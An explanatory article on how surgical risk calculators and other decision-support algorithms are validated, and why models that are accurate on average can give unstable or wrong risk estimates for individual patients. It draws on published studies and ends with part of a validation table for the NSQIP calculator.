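# When surgical decision-support algorithms fail individual patients

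## What surgical decision-support algorithms do and how their accuracy is measured

A surgical decision-support algorithm is software that turns a patient's data into something a clinician can act on, such as a risk estimate, a recommended treatment, an alert, or a mark on a screen showing where an anatomical structure lies. Some are regression formulas that weigh age, illness and type of operation. Others use machine learning, which fits more flexible rules to the records of past patients. Either way, the output depends on what happened to earlier patients whose recorded data resembled the current patient's.

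Surgical decision-support algorithms can be accurate across a population but badly wrong for one patient. This is partly because accuracy is measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results and all describe performance across groups of patients.

### Four kinds of tool

Surgeons use risk calculators to help decide whether to operate and how much preparation and aftercare to arrange. The best known comes from the American College of Surgeons (ACS), which collects outcomes from hospitals in its National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP). ACS describes a version built from data on more than 5 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. It uses the planned procedure and 20 facts about the patient to predict 19 outcomes within 30 days of surgery.

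POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is a phone app for emergency operations, trained on the same register. Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues (2023) explain in *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* that it follows a sequence of splits on key variables until it reaches a prediction. A blood result may therefore strongly affect the prediction for one patient but not be used at all for another. MySurgeryRisk draws its inputs automatically from the electronic health record and predicts eight major complications and death, according to Rohatgi and Mathur (2026) in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*.

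During an operation, decisions concern the next few minutes. Monitoring alerts help the anaesthetist make these decisions. The most studied, the Hypotension Prediction Index, analyses the arterial pressure waveform and warns of low blood pressure a few minutes before it occurs, which leaves time to give fluid or a drug, or to wait. Image-guidance software labels anatomy or suspected tumour in the live picture to help the surgeon decide where to cut. To build this software, developers need large numbers of surgical videos on which experts have marked the structures. Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, identify the shortage of such videos as a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

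Clinicians can also describe a case to a large language model, a system trained on text that answers in prose, and ask what it would advise. Evidence on this use is still at an early stage. Alghoul and colleagues cover a comparison in colorectal surgery by Zeng and colleagues, in which a language model followed treatment guidelines about as well as clinicians did. Agreement with guidelines is a reasonable measure when the output is prose without a probability, but it does not show whether the guideline suited the patient. A randomised trial of a perioperative chatbot, which Rohatgi and Mathur describe, instead measured the time doctors spent on documentation and found no overall saving for residents.

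### From data entry to decision

In an invented example, a surgeon proposes to remove the diseased segment of bowel from a 74-year-old man with colon cancer. She opens the NSQIP calculator in a browser. ACS does not allow hospitals to build the calculator into their record systems or automate it, so someone has to enter the patient's details by hand, including the procedure code, his age, his body mass index, whether he is being treated for high blood pressure, and his ASA class (an anaesthetist's grading of how ill a patient is).

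If she does not know one of the answers, ACS's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* tells users to leave that field at its default setting, which is usually "No". The calculator then treats a condition nobody checked for as one the man does not have. The advice is practical, since few people would use a calculator that rejected incomplete entries, but it lowers the estimate whenever the true answer is a "Yes" that raises risk.

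According to *Applicability of the surgical risk calculator by the American College of Surgeons*, the calculator shows each result as a percentage, labelled below average, average or above average. The man's chance of a serious complication might be 14%, which is above average. Because his operation is on the colon, he also gets a figure for the risk of a leak where the surgeon joins the bowel ends. All of these figures cover only the first 30 days after surgery, because the register stops there, so they don't include a complication on day 40.

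A surgeon may know that earlier radiotherapy has scarred a patient's abdomen, but the algorithm has no input field for this. She can press a button marked "Surgeon Adjustment of Risk", which raises the predicted risk of every outcome, including pneumonia and wound infection, by one or two standard deviations, whatever her reason for concern. The button cannot lower an estimate.

The man still has to decide, and the 14% figure does not settle the choice. He could have the operation next week, postpone it for a few weeks of exercise and better nutrition, which surgeons call prehabilitation, or decline it. Such figures do influence people. *Artificial Intelligence and Surgical Decision-Making* (Loftus, Tighe and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study of 150 patients in which, after seeing their calculator results, 70% said they would take part in prehabilitation and 40% said they would delay surgery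 for it.

Getting that number wrong is more serious in surgery because the harm can be irreversible. A physician can often stop a wrongly prescribed tablet, but a surgeon cannot put back a length of bowel. A patient denied an operation because of an inflated estimate may be beyond surgery by the time anyone questions it. Time is also short. Loftus and colleagues point out that surgeons must often decide urgent cases before they can gather all the relevant data, and Rohatgi and Mathur add that time in the operating room is for treating the patient, which leaves little for assessing an algorithm's output.

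Surgeons also do not always agree on the right decision, which can make a bad recommendation hard to spot. In another study that Loftus and colleagues summarise, researchers gave 767 surgeons written emergency cases, and the decision to operate varied from 49% to 85%.

### Ranking patients and getting the number right

A model's training population is the set of patients whose records, images or operations it learned from. Even a large training population can include few patients of a particular kind. If a condition affects 1 person in 100,000, 5 million operations include about 50 people with it, spread across procedures ranging from hernia repair to liver resection.

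Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. For example, suppose a model predicted risks of 30% and 10% for two patients who had a complication, and 20% and 5% for two who did not. Pairing each patient who had a complication with each who did not gives four pairs. The model ranks three of them correctly and one incorrectly (the 10% against the 20%), so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

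Halving all four predictions would not change their order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but every patient would hear a different number. Discrimination therefore does not measure whether the predicted event happens to about 14% of patients given a 14% risk.

Calibration can, at least for groups. It is the agreement between predicted risks and the frequencies observed among patients given those risks. If 200 patients each receive a prediction of 10%, a calibrated model should see about 20 events among them. The observed-to-expected ratio, or O/E, puts this in one figure:

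O/E = events that occurred ÷ sum of the predicted risks

If a model predicts 20 events among 200 patients and 30 occur, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is 30/20, or 1.5, which means the model underestimated risk. A ratio below 1 means it overestimated risk. Because overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others, careful researchers also compare predicted and observed event rates within separate risk bands.

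The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% contributes 0.64 if the complication occurs and 0.04 if it does not. The score is hard to interpret on its own because even a poor model gets a low score when events are rare. If 5% of patients have a complication, a model that predicts 5% for everyone scores 0.0475, even though it does not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

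In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of risk models on more than 220,000 adult cardiac surgery patients. Machine-learning models reached an AUROC of about 0.83 for death in hospital, against about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established regression score, but did not improve calibration. Magouliotis and colleagues argue that most studies in the field assess discrimination and go no further, and that a "well ranked but numerically wrong" estimate can lead to some patients being denied surgery that would help them and others having operations they should have avoided.

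The harm from an inaccurate risk estimate depends on the decision threshold, the predicted risk at which the recommended action changes. If the man with colon cancer is in a hospital that books an intensive-care bed at a predicted risk of 15%, he will go to an ordinary ward because his estimate is 14%. If his true risk is 16%, an error of only two points has changed his care. Another patient's estimate could be 2% when the true risk is 8%, and that six-point error would not change the plan.

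Thresholds also discard information. Loftus and colleagues use the example of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. A meta-analysis put its best cutoff for suspecting a leak on the third day after colorectal surgery at 172 mg/L. That cutoff groups a patient at 173 with one at 1,000 rather than with one at 171.

### A thousand patients at 5%

A model can have good accuracy figures and still be seriously wrong about some patients. In an invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 5% risk of a major complication. The true risk is 4% for 950 of them and 24% for the other 50, who share a feature that the model does not use. The example assumes that complications occur at exactly the true rates.

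| Patients | Predicted risk | True risk | Expected events | Observed events | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 5% | 4% | 47.5 | 38 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 5% | 24% | 2.5 | 12 | 4.8 |
| All 1,000 | 5% | 5% on average | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The model predicted 50 events and 50 occurred. Splitting patients into bands of predicted risk would not expose the problem, because all 1,000 are in the same band, where the observed frequency matches the prediction. The model is therefore calibrated by the definition above, but its risk estimate is wrong for every patient, by one percentage point for 950 and by 19 points for the other 50.

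The other measures do little to distinguish the flat 5% prediction from a model that assigns the true risks of 4% and 24%. The Brier score would improve only from 0.0475 to 0.0456, a difference few readers of a validation study would notice. The AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, which is a real gain, but most researchers would consider 0.60 poor even though the model has every risk right.

The effect on the 50 patients depends largely on the hospital's threshold for extra care. If it offers closer monitoring at a predicted risk of 10%, none of the 50 gets it, though all of them should. The other 950 are barely affected, because risks of 4% and 5% lead to the same care.

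If the hospital recorded the feature that the 50 patients share, an analyst who thought to look could find the error by separating them and counting 12 complications where the model predicted 2.5. If nobody recorded the feature, reanalyzing the same data won't reveal the error. Real cases are also harder than this example because nobody can observe a patient's true risk, only whether the complication happened.

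### Internal and external validation

Researchers estimate all of these measures by validation, which compares a model's predictions with outcomes in patients it did not learn from. In internal validation, those patients come from the same source as the training population. For example, a hospital with records of 10,000 operations might train a model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its data, but it cannot show how the model performs elsewhere, because both groups of patients had the same surgeons and laboratory, and their records were kept in the same way. External validation uses patients from another hospital, region or country. Temporal validation uses later patients at the same hospital to check whether a model has gone out of date.

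POTTER was developed on data from 382,960 emergency patients, in whom Loftus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested it on 194 patients in Sorocaba, Brazil, including 25 trauma cases, which it was not designed for. The AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.98). They call this performance excellent, and it is excellent for ranking patients by risk. But they give no calibration results, so a surgeon in Sorocaba cannot tell from the study whether a predicted 10% risk means 10% there. The sample was also small, with 20 deaths. If one patient in 20 had belonged to a misjudged minority like the one in the invented example, that group would have had about ten people, far too few for the errors to show up in the AUROC.

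Few tools get even this much testing. Rohatgi and Mathur cite a systematic review of 103 machine-learning tools in perioperative medicine, of which 75% had been validated at a single centre and 13% had been validated externally. *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models*, a review of models for colorectal cancer surgery, rates most of the studies it covers at high risk of bias, partly because they neglected calibration and external validation. The NSQIP calculator has had more outside scrutiny than most tools, some of it unfavourable. For example, *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Ergin, Ergin and colleagues, 2026) checked the discrimination and calibration of version 4.0.4 in 198 emergency operations for colorectal cancer.

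### How mature the evidence is

The September 2026 scoping review by Alghoul and colleagues included 55 sources published from 2019 to 2025, but 47 of these are reviews of other people's studies and only eight are primary research. Two of the eight reported external validation, and four contributed prospective evidence, meaning that researchers collected new data instead of using old records. Most of the literature measures predictions and contains little about what clinicians did with them. The reviewers rate readiness as moderate for preoperative tools, low to moderate for postoperative tools and low for tools used during operations. They warn that "moderate" is a relative grade and does not mean ready for routine use.

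The eight studies in that review are not a full count of the primary research. The reviewers discarded 2,124 of their 2,900 records as insufficiently relevant before formal screening began. In *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for tools with prospective testing and found 19 studies, including eight randomised trials. None of those 19 is among the first review's eight studies.

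The 19 studies give a fuller picture, but 11 of them concern the Hypotension Prediction Index, and its manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, helped fund seven of those 11. External validation was infrequent, and no study fully met the reporting standard for prediction models. None of the studies covers image guidance or language models.

Recent trials of the blood-pressure alerts found less low blood pressure during surgery but have not shown that patients recover better. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* reports a randomised pilot of 75 patients having major face, jaw or throat surgery. The group treated with the help of alerts had a median of three episodes of low blood pressure, against seven in the control group. Another pilot randomised 150 patients having lung surgery and also found less low blood pressure in the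 alert group. *Year in Review 2025* reports that kidney injury, one of the harms that steadier pressure might prevent, occurred in five patients (6.7%) in the alert group and three (4.2%) in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm.

The most developed preoperative example comes from Denmark, where Rosen and colleagues trained a model on registry data from 18,403 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They validated it externally in 806 patients and then used it in the care of 194. The model predicted each patient's risk of death within a year and sorted patients into four risk groups. Each group had its own package of preparation and support, which was more intensive for groups at higher risk. According to *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, severe complications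 occurred in 19.1% of the patients whose care used the model, compared with 28.0% of those who had standard care.

It is unclear whether the model caused the fall of nearly nine percentage points, which would be an important effect if it did. This was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that the effect of the predictions cannot be separated from that of the extra care that came with them. Exercise and attention might have helped those patients however they had been sorted.

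The same Danish group has designed a randomised trial, AIDPRO-CRC, that comes closer to isolating the algorithm's contribution. According to its trial listing, *AI-assisted risk-guided perioperative care for colorectal cancer surgery*, patients in one arm receive preparation and support based on an expert's estimate of their risk, while in the other arm the estimate is made with the model's help. The trial will compare complications, deaths and readmissions averaged over each arm, so a small group of patients whom the model misjudged could do worse without changing the result.

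## Why a model that is accurate on average can be wrong for one patient

A trial can show that care guided by a risk model improves results on average without showing that the model gave any one patient the right risk. This is partly because models learn from limited and imperfect data, and partly because the right risk for one person is hard to define.

### One man, five event rates

The 74-year-old man with colon cancer had a 14% chance of a serious complication according to the calculator. Suppose he also had radiotherapy to his abdomen years ago, and that he cycles every day. His surgeon searches an invented register of earlier patients and finds that he belongs to all of these groups:

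| Group | Patients | Serious complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had this operation | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| Men in their seventies | 900 | 126 | 14% |
| Men in their seventies who exercise daily | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Men in their seventies with earlier abdominal radiotherapy | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Men in their seventies with both features | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Each group's complication rate was calculated correctly, and the patient belongs to every group. With a 15% threshold for an intensive-care bed, he gets a bed if the surgeon uses the rate for the radiotherapy group, but not if she uses the rate for men who exercise. The last group resembles him most, but it has only three people, so one complication more or fewer would have changed its rate from 33% to 67% or 0%. If she kept adding facts about him, the group would eventually include only him, and his outcome isn't known yet.

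A patient's risk is estimated from the event rate in a group of similar patients, called a reference class. Each patient belongs to indefinitely many groups and so has as many possible risks, and the data do not settle which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces the point to the logician John Venn, who made it in 1866. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in a long series, called it "total nonsense" to name any particular value as an individual's risk.

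A risk model's inputs determine the reference class for each patient. If radiotherapy is not an input, the man's estimate is based on patients of his age and health, whether or not they had radiotherapy. Adding it would help him, but it would not end the problem. In the invented example of 1,000 patients at 5%, the "true risk" of 24% was a rate among 50 people, and another feature could divide those 50 into groups with different risks.

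Stern uses an example with six patients to show that accuracy measures cannot determine which grouping is right. Three of the six have the event. A method sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this (three possible pairs of patients with the event, times three possible patients without it). All nine have the same calibration and the same discrimination (an AUROC of 0.67), but every patient is high-risk in some of them and low-risk in others.

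Real models disagree in much the same way. Stern reports that Lemeshow and colleagues compared two models for predicting death in intensive care by applying them to 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their predictions differed by only one percentage point on average. For 19.8% of patients, however, they differed by more than 20 points, and for another 19.1% by 10 to 20 points. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors but shared only three, so they placed the same patient in very different groups.

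The surgical evidence that Stern collects supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Orr and colleagues applied four models for death after coronary bypass surgery to 868 patients and found moderate agreement between the scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.72. As Stern concedes, the models in some of these comparisons were not equally accurate, so part of the disagreement may come from some models being worse.

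An estimate can be wrong for one patient even if there is no single true risk. It is wrong if facts that someone could have known about the patient put them in a group with a clearly different rate of the predicted outcome, and that rate would have changed their care.

### Chance and ignorance

Two men can have identical values for every input of the best possible model, yet one may have a leak while the other recovers normally. Statisticians call this remaining chance aleatoric uncertainty. Both results are consistent with an estimated leak risk of 14%, so a surgeon can't tell from a single bad outcome that the model failed.

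Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about what the best possible model is, while aleatoric uncertainty is the chance variation that even that model could not predict. The line between them depends on what the hospital measures. If the hospital doesn't record earlier radiotherapy, the extra postoperative leaks that radiotherapy causes look like chance, but recording it makes part of that variation predictable.

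Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, divide epistemic uncertainty into three types. One of these, estimation uncertainty, comes from training on a limited number of patients. If the developers had sampled different patients from the same hospitals, the same method would have produced somewhat different weights and given the man a different figure. A larger sample reduces this variation, and an ordinary confidence interval describes it.

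Model uncertainty comes from the developers' choices. They choose the type of model, the candidate inputs, and whether age enters as a straight line, a curve or a set of bands, and several options are usually defensible.

Applicability uncertainty arises because the setting where clinicians use a model may differ from the one that produced its training data. One hospital may count every wound infection as a complication, while another counts only those that need treatment. Patients and care also differ between hospitals and change over time, which is a form of distribution shift. The researchers' skill and preferences affect all three types of uncertainty. Clinicians normally see none of this uncertainty, because a published tool is one model from one study.

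### The same 100 patients, 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues measured the size of each type of uncertainty in the decision whether to refer a patient with a suspicious ovarian tumour to a gynaecological oncologist, a surgeon who specialises in such cancers. They had records of 1,122 patients who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set 100 of them aside as test patients.

Their preferred model was a logistic regression, a formula that weighs each input and converts the total into a probability. It used six inputs: age, the tumour's largest diameter, the proportion of it that is solid, a blood marker called CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether ultrasound showed small projections with blood flow. They then varied the recipe:

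- They built the model in 33 ways, changing how the regression handled continuous measurements and selected inputs, or replacing it with random forests or XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees.
- They prepared the data in six ways, basing tumour size on diameters or volumes and using three methods to deal with missing CA125 values.
- They trained on patients from one of three hospitals, in Leuven, Malmö or Rome.

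Multiplying 33 by 6 by 3 gives 594 scenarios. For each scenario, the team drew 100 random training samples and fitted a model to each, producing 59,400 models. They did this with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients, so each of the 100 test patients received 59,400 estimates of the same risk at each sample size.

The team summarised the spread in two ways. A patient's 95% range is the difference between the largest and smallest of her 59,400 estimates after discarding the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5%. If the remaining estimates run from 0.10 to 0.49, the range is 0.39. Decision uncertainty is the share of models that disagree with the majority about whether to refer her, where a risk of 10% or more means referral. If 30 of 100 models would refer a patient and 70 would not, her decision uncertainty is 30%. The maximum is 50%, when the models are evenly split.

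| Training patients | Mean 95% range, estimation only | Mean 95% range, all sources | Decision uncertainty, estimation only | Decision uncertainty, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

The "estimation only" columns come from 100 copies of the preferred model, each trained on a different sample. With 10,000 training patients, these copies give each patient nearly the same estimate. But when the method, the data handling and the hospital also vary, one patient's estimates spread over 39 percentage points on average, only slightly less than with a twenty-fifth of the data. For the patient with the widest range, the estimates covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. The mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row under both conditions, so a reader of a validation study would not see this variation.

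No single choice explains the result. For logistic regression with 10,000 training patients, the mean range was 0.11 when only the hospital changed, 0.09 when only the data handling changed, and 0.11 when only the modelling choices changed. Changing the hospital had the largest effect on decisions, with a mean decision uncertainty of 8%. Since one differing decision among three models counts as 33%, the models must have given conflicting decisions for roughly a quarter of the patients. The hospitals' training data were very different, with about 23% of tumours malignant in Malmö and 50% in Rome.

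With the same 10,000 patients, estimation uncertainty alone produced a range of 0.04 for logistic regression, but still 0.17 for random forests and 0.14 for XGBoost.

### How far to trust the 0.39

Some of the 59,400 models were poor, which inflates the spread. The AUROC of 0.93 is a mean, and individual models trained on 10,000 patients ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some models were built using methods that careful developers would avoid, such as splitting a continuous measurement in two at its median. One method filled in missing CA125 values according to whether the tumour had proved malignant, which nobody knows about a new patient. Barreñada and colleagues had reason to include bad practice, which is common in published models according to reviews. Still, a hospital choosing between two well-made models would probably see less disagreement than 0.39.

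Malignancy was also common, affecting 49% of the test patients. Estimates tend to vary less when an event is rare, so a 39-point range would be unlikely for an outcome such as death after a routine hernia repair. Decisions can still be unstable if the threshold falls within the range of the estimates.

Other features of the study make the problem look smaller than it is. All 59,400 models used the same six inputs, so the experiment largely leaves out the reference class problem, which was a major reason the intensive-care models disagreed. The researchers also had to use existing records, which limited how far they could vary measurements and populations.

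It is harder to judge how much the use of synthetic training data matters. No hospital had 10,000 suitable patients, so the team used software to model the patterns in roughly 1,000 real patients per hospital and generate 100,000 similar artificial ones. With samples of 400, the real and synthetic records gave almost the same results (a mean range of 0.46 in both, and decision uncertainty of 11% for real and 12% for synthetic), but there were too few real patients to repeat this check with samples of 10,000. Software trained on 1,000 patients cannot generate reliable information about a kind of tumour that none of them had, so the study can't show whether 10,000 real patients, with their unusual cases, would give estimates as stable as the synthetic ones did (0.04).

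### Five predictions of a blood clot

A second study used only real patients and a much simpler problem. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) studied 6,087 people with leg symptoms that might mean a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs. Ultrasound found a clot in 1,146 of them (19%). The researchers gave the same six inputs, five of them yes-or-no facts, to five types of model: standard logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the weights to avoid overreacting to the data), a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network.

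The models' predictions for individual patients differed much more than their AUROCs, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, close enough that many readers would treat the models as interchangeable. The predictions differed for two reasons, which call for different responses.

One problem was poor calibration. The random forest overestimated risk in parts of the range, and the support vector machine underestimated it. A developer can detect this kind of error and then correct or discard the model.

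Models that passed this test fairly well still differed. For patient 195, the random forest estimated a risk of 0% and the support vector machine 10%. The three better models were much closer together, with estimates of 1.1% from standard regression, 1.2% from the neural network and 2.8% from ridge regression. But the study used a decision threshold of 2%, which is low because a missed clot can kill. Ridge regression put the patient above that threshold, and the other two put the patient below it.

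For patient 1142, the five risk estimates ranged from 3% to 37%. All of them were above the 2% threshold, so the disagreement did not change the decision.

Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the neural network's calibration as good, but there is reason to doubt this. About 5% of the patients the network classified as negative had a clot, which is too many for a model that is well calibrated at low risks and puts these patients below 2%. Some of the difference between the network and standard regression may therefore be ordinary miscalibration at the risks that matter here. The researchers also tested each model on the data used to train it, so the study provides little evidence about how any of them would perform on new patients.

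### Four levels of stability

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) offer a way to see part of this problem before a model reaches the clinic. They ask how much a model's predictions would change if the developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population. They distinguish four levels at which predictions can be stable: the average risk, the distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups, and the risks of individuals.

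They illustrate the levels with a simulation in which they set each person's true risk. Half the population had the event. They developed 1,000 models, each from a different sample of 100 people, and applied them all to the same 100,000 other people.

At the first level, 95% of the models gave an average risk between about 0.42 and 0.58, reasonably close to the true 0.50. At the second level, the shape of the risk distribution and the calibration both varied visibly between models. At the third level, the average estimate for one low-risk subgroup was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so one model's estimate could be three times another's. At the fourth level, estimates for a person with a true risk of about 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

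A sample can therefore be large enough for the first two levels but too small for the others. In this simulation, a standard formula gave a minimum sample size of 385 people. With that many, the average and the calibration were fairly stable, but individual estimates still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the estimate for someone with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1.

Developers of real models have only one sample, so Riley and Collins recommend bootstrapping. The developers draw patients at random from their own data, returning each one before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear in it more than once and others not at all. The developers then repeat every step of model building on the new sample and use the resulting model to predict each original patient's risk. They do all this at least 200 times, and each round gives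 every patient another risk estimate.

The classification instability index is the proportion of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. If 80 of 200 bootstrap models put the man with colon cancer at or above the 15% threshold, his index is 0.40. In that case, the decision to send him to an ordinary ward depended heavily on which patients were in the training sample.

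In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) examined how much a patient's estimated risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack could vary. When they trained a model on 40,830 patients, someone with an estimated risk of 0.20 had alternative estimates between about 0.15 and 0.25. When they trained on 500 patients, the alternatives ranged from about 0 to 0.8, and some patients with an estimate of 0.20 had a 15 to 20% chance of an alternative estimate below a threshold of 0.10. Yet the small model's AUROC, which summarises performance across all patients, varied little, with 95% of its values between 0.77 and 0.82.

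Some models can give a patient a different risk estimate when they are retrained on the same data. Developers of neural networks usually start training from random weights and feed in the patients in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained networks 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients, changing only the random starting number. For people with a true risk of 0.4 to 0.5, the larger network's estimates spread over about 14 percentage points. In this case, drawing new training samples produced a much larger spread of 49 points, although Miller and Blume call such effects comparable. Logistic regression with a standard solver gave the same estimates every time it was retrained on the same data.

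A stable estimate can still be wrong. Bootstrapping resamples the developers' existing patients, so it can't show what would happen in another hospital or with another input. In the example of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, every bootstrap model would again give the 50 high-risk patients a risk near 5%. Agreement among well-calibrated models should increase confidence in a prediction, as Yusufujiang and colleagues suggest, but only against errors that the models don't share.

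### Whether an unstable estimate is useless

Risk estimates can still be useful to a patient when good models give her figures as far apart as 10% and 49%. For patient 1142, for example, every estimate from 3% to 37% led to the same action. Instability matters to a decision when the plausible estimates lie on both sides of the threshold, and for many patients they don't. In the ovarian study, decision uncertainty averaged 11% even though the estimates varied widely.

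A surgeon who ignores the model relies on her own judgement, which draws on patients she remembers. Those patients are also a reference class, usually a small one that nobody has checked. The 767 surgeons who read the same written emergency cases disagreed about whether to operate. An unstable estimate is still useful if decisions made with it are better than decisions made without it, and researchers have to measure that directly.

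In the ovarian study, 49 of the 100 test patients had cancer. A referral threshold of 10% implies that missing one cancer is as bad as making nine unnecessary referrals. By a rough calculation on that scale, the preferred model trained on 10,000 patients typically gave the same benefit as referring everybody except nine patients with benign tumours. Sparing nine in 100 patients an unnecessary referral is a real gain, and the model achieves it even though its estimates for individual patients are uncertain.

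Barreñada and colleagues defend prediction models with this kind of result. They argue that benefit across a population is enough to justify using a model to guide decisions. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that two models may be equally useful overall but give different recommendations on whether to treat a particular patient.

This argument is convincing for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model, provided that someone has shown the benefit in patients like the hospital's own. Nobody has shown this for most surgical tools. Stern makes a similar distinction, arguing that disagreement between models weakens the clinical case for using individual risk estimates but not the economic case for using them to allocate resources.

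### The patient in the room

The patient wants to know whether she should have the referral, and the average benefit does not tell her whether she is one of the people the model serves well. On the scale just described, a model that spares nine patients and misses no cancer scores the same as one that spares 18 and misses one. A health service may reasonably be indifferent between the two models, but the patient whose cancer the second one misses would not be, and she may have been assessed with that model only because her hospital bought it.

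The defence also doesn't settle what anyone should tell her. Barreñada and colleagues say that clinicians should acknowledge the uncertainty, and that they can personalise the conversation about the estimate but never the estimate itself. How clinicians should discuss uncertainty that is poorly measured is a question they leave to further research.

Riley, Collins and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) that every model should come with a statement of how uncertain its estimates are. The patient groups they consulted generally wanted this information. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's figure of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. This person thought that knowing the uncertainty might have led to different treatment.

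Riley and colleagues do not recommend that clinicians always tell patients the range of uncertainty around a predicted risk. A risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 or the 70, and adding a range can confuse or frighten people. A range also means different things to different patients. In their example, a model puts a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide that even a 10% risk does not justify a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because his risk could be that high.

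A printed interval can mislead. The methods that Riley and colleagues describe for calculating one from the development data mainly capture estimation uncertainty. In the ovarian study, estimation uncertainty shrank to 0.04 while the full spread remained at 0.39. A patient who is shown a narrow interval may trust the figure more than she should, and a larger training sample narrows the interval further.

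A surgeon can partly work around this problem by asking whether the decision would change within a plausible range of risks. If the man with colon cancer would want the operation at both 8% and 30%, uncertainty about his reference class need not delay it, although it may still affect where he recovers. If his choice would change, it is worth gathering more information, starting with his earlier radiotherapy. Some systems use a similar approach called deferral, in which they withhold estimates that are too uncertain and pass those cases to a clinician.

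Patients with unusual combinations of characteristics most need such a warning. Riley and colleagues point out that estimates are most uncertain for people who are poorly represented in the development data, because the model has few similar patients to learn from.

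## How patients come to differ from the data a risk model learned from

Some patients are poorly represented in a model's training data because their condition is rare everywhere. Others are ordinary patients at a hospital unlike the ones that supplied the data. A little notation helps to show where the difference lies. Write X for the data entered about a patient, such as age and type of operation, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the complication happens and 0 if it does not. Any population of patients then has two parts:

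P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

A risk model tries to learn P(Y | X), which is how often a complication (Y) happens among patients with the same data (X). P(X) is how common each kind of patient is. Distribution shift can change either one. Hospitals can also record X or Y differently, which may look like a difference between the patients themselves.

### Emergency bowel surgery in Istanbul

Ergin and colleagues tested the NSQIP calculator on 198 patients who had emergency surgery to remove a colorectal cancer at one Istanbul hospital between 2020 and 2024. They compared its predictions with the outcomes in the hospital's records 30 days after surgery. They left out another 36 patients whose records were incomplete.

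| Outcome | Observed | Expected | O/E (95% confidence interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 25 | 24.3 | 1.03 (0.67–1.52) | 0.882 |
| Ileus (the bowel stops moving) | 67 | 72.3 | 0.93 (0.72–1.18) | 0.584 |
| Pneumonia | 50 | 14.4 | 3.48 (2.58–4.58) | 0.768 |
| Cardiac complication | 28 | 7.7 | 3.62 (2.41–5.23) | 0.799 |
| Surgical site infection | 80 | 25.4 | 3.15 (2.49–3.92) | 0.544 |
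| Leak (118 patients with a bowel join) | 12 | 5.6 | 2.13 (1.10–3.72) | 0.583 |
| Discharge to a care facility | 4 | 55.7 | 0.07 (0.02–0.18) | 0.643 |

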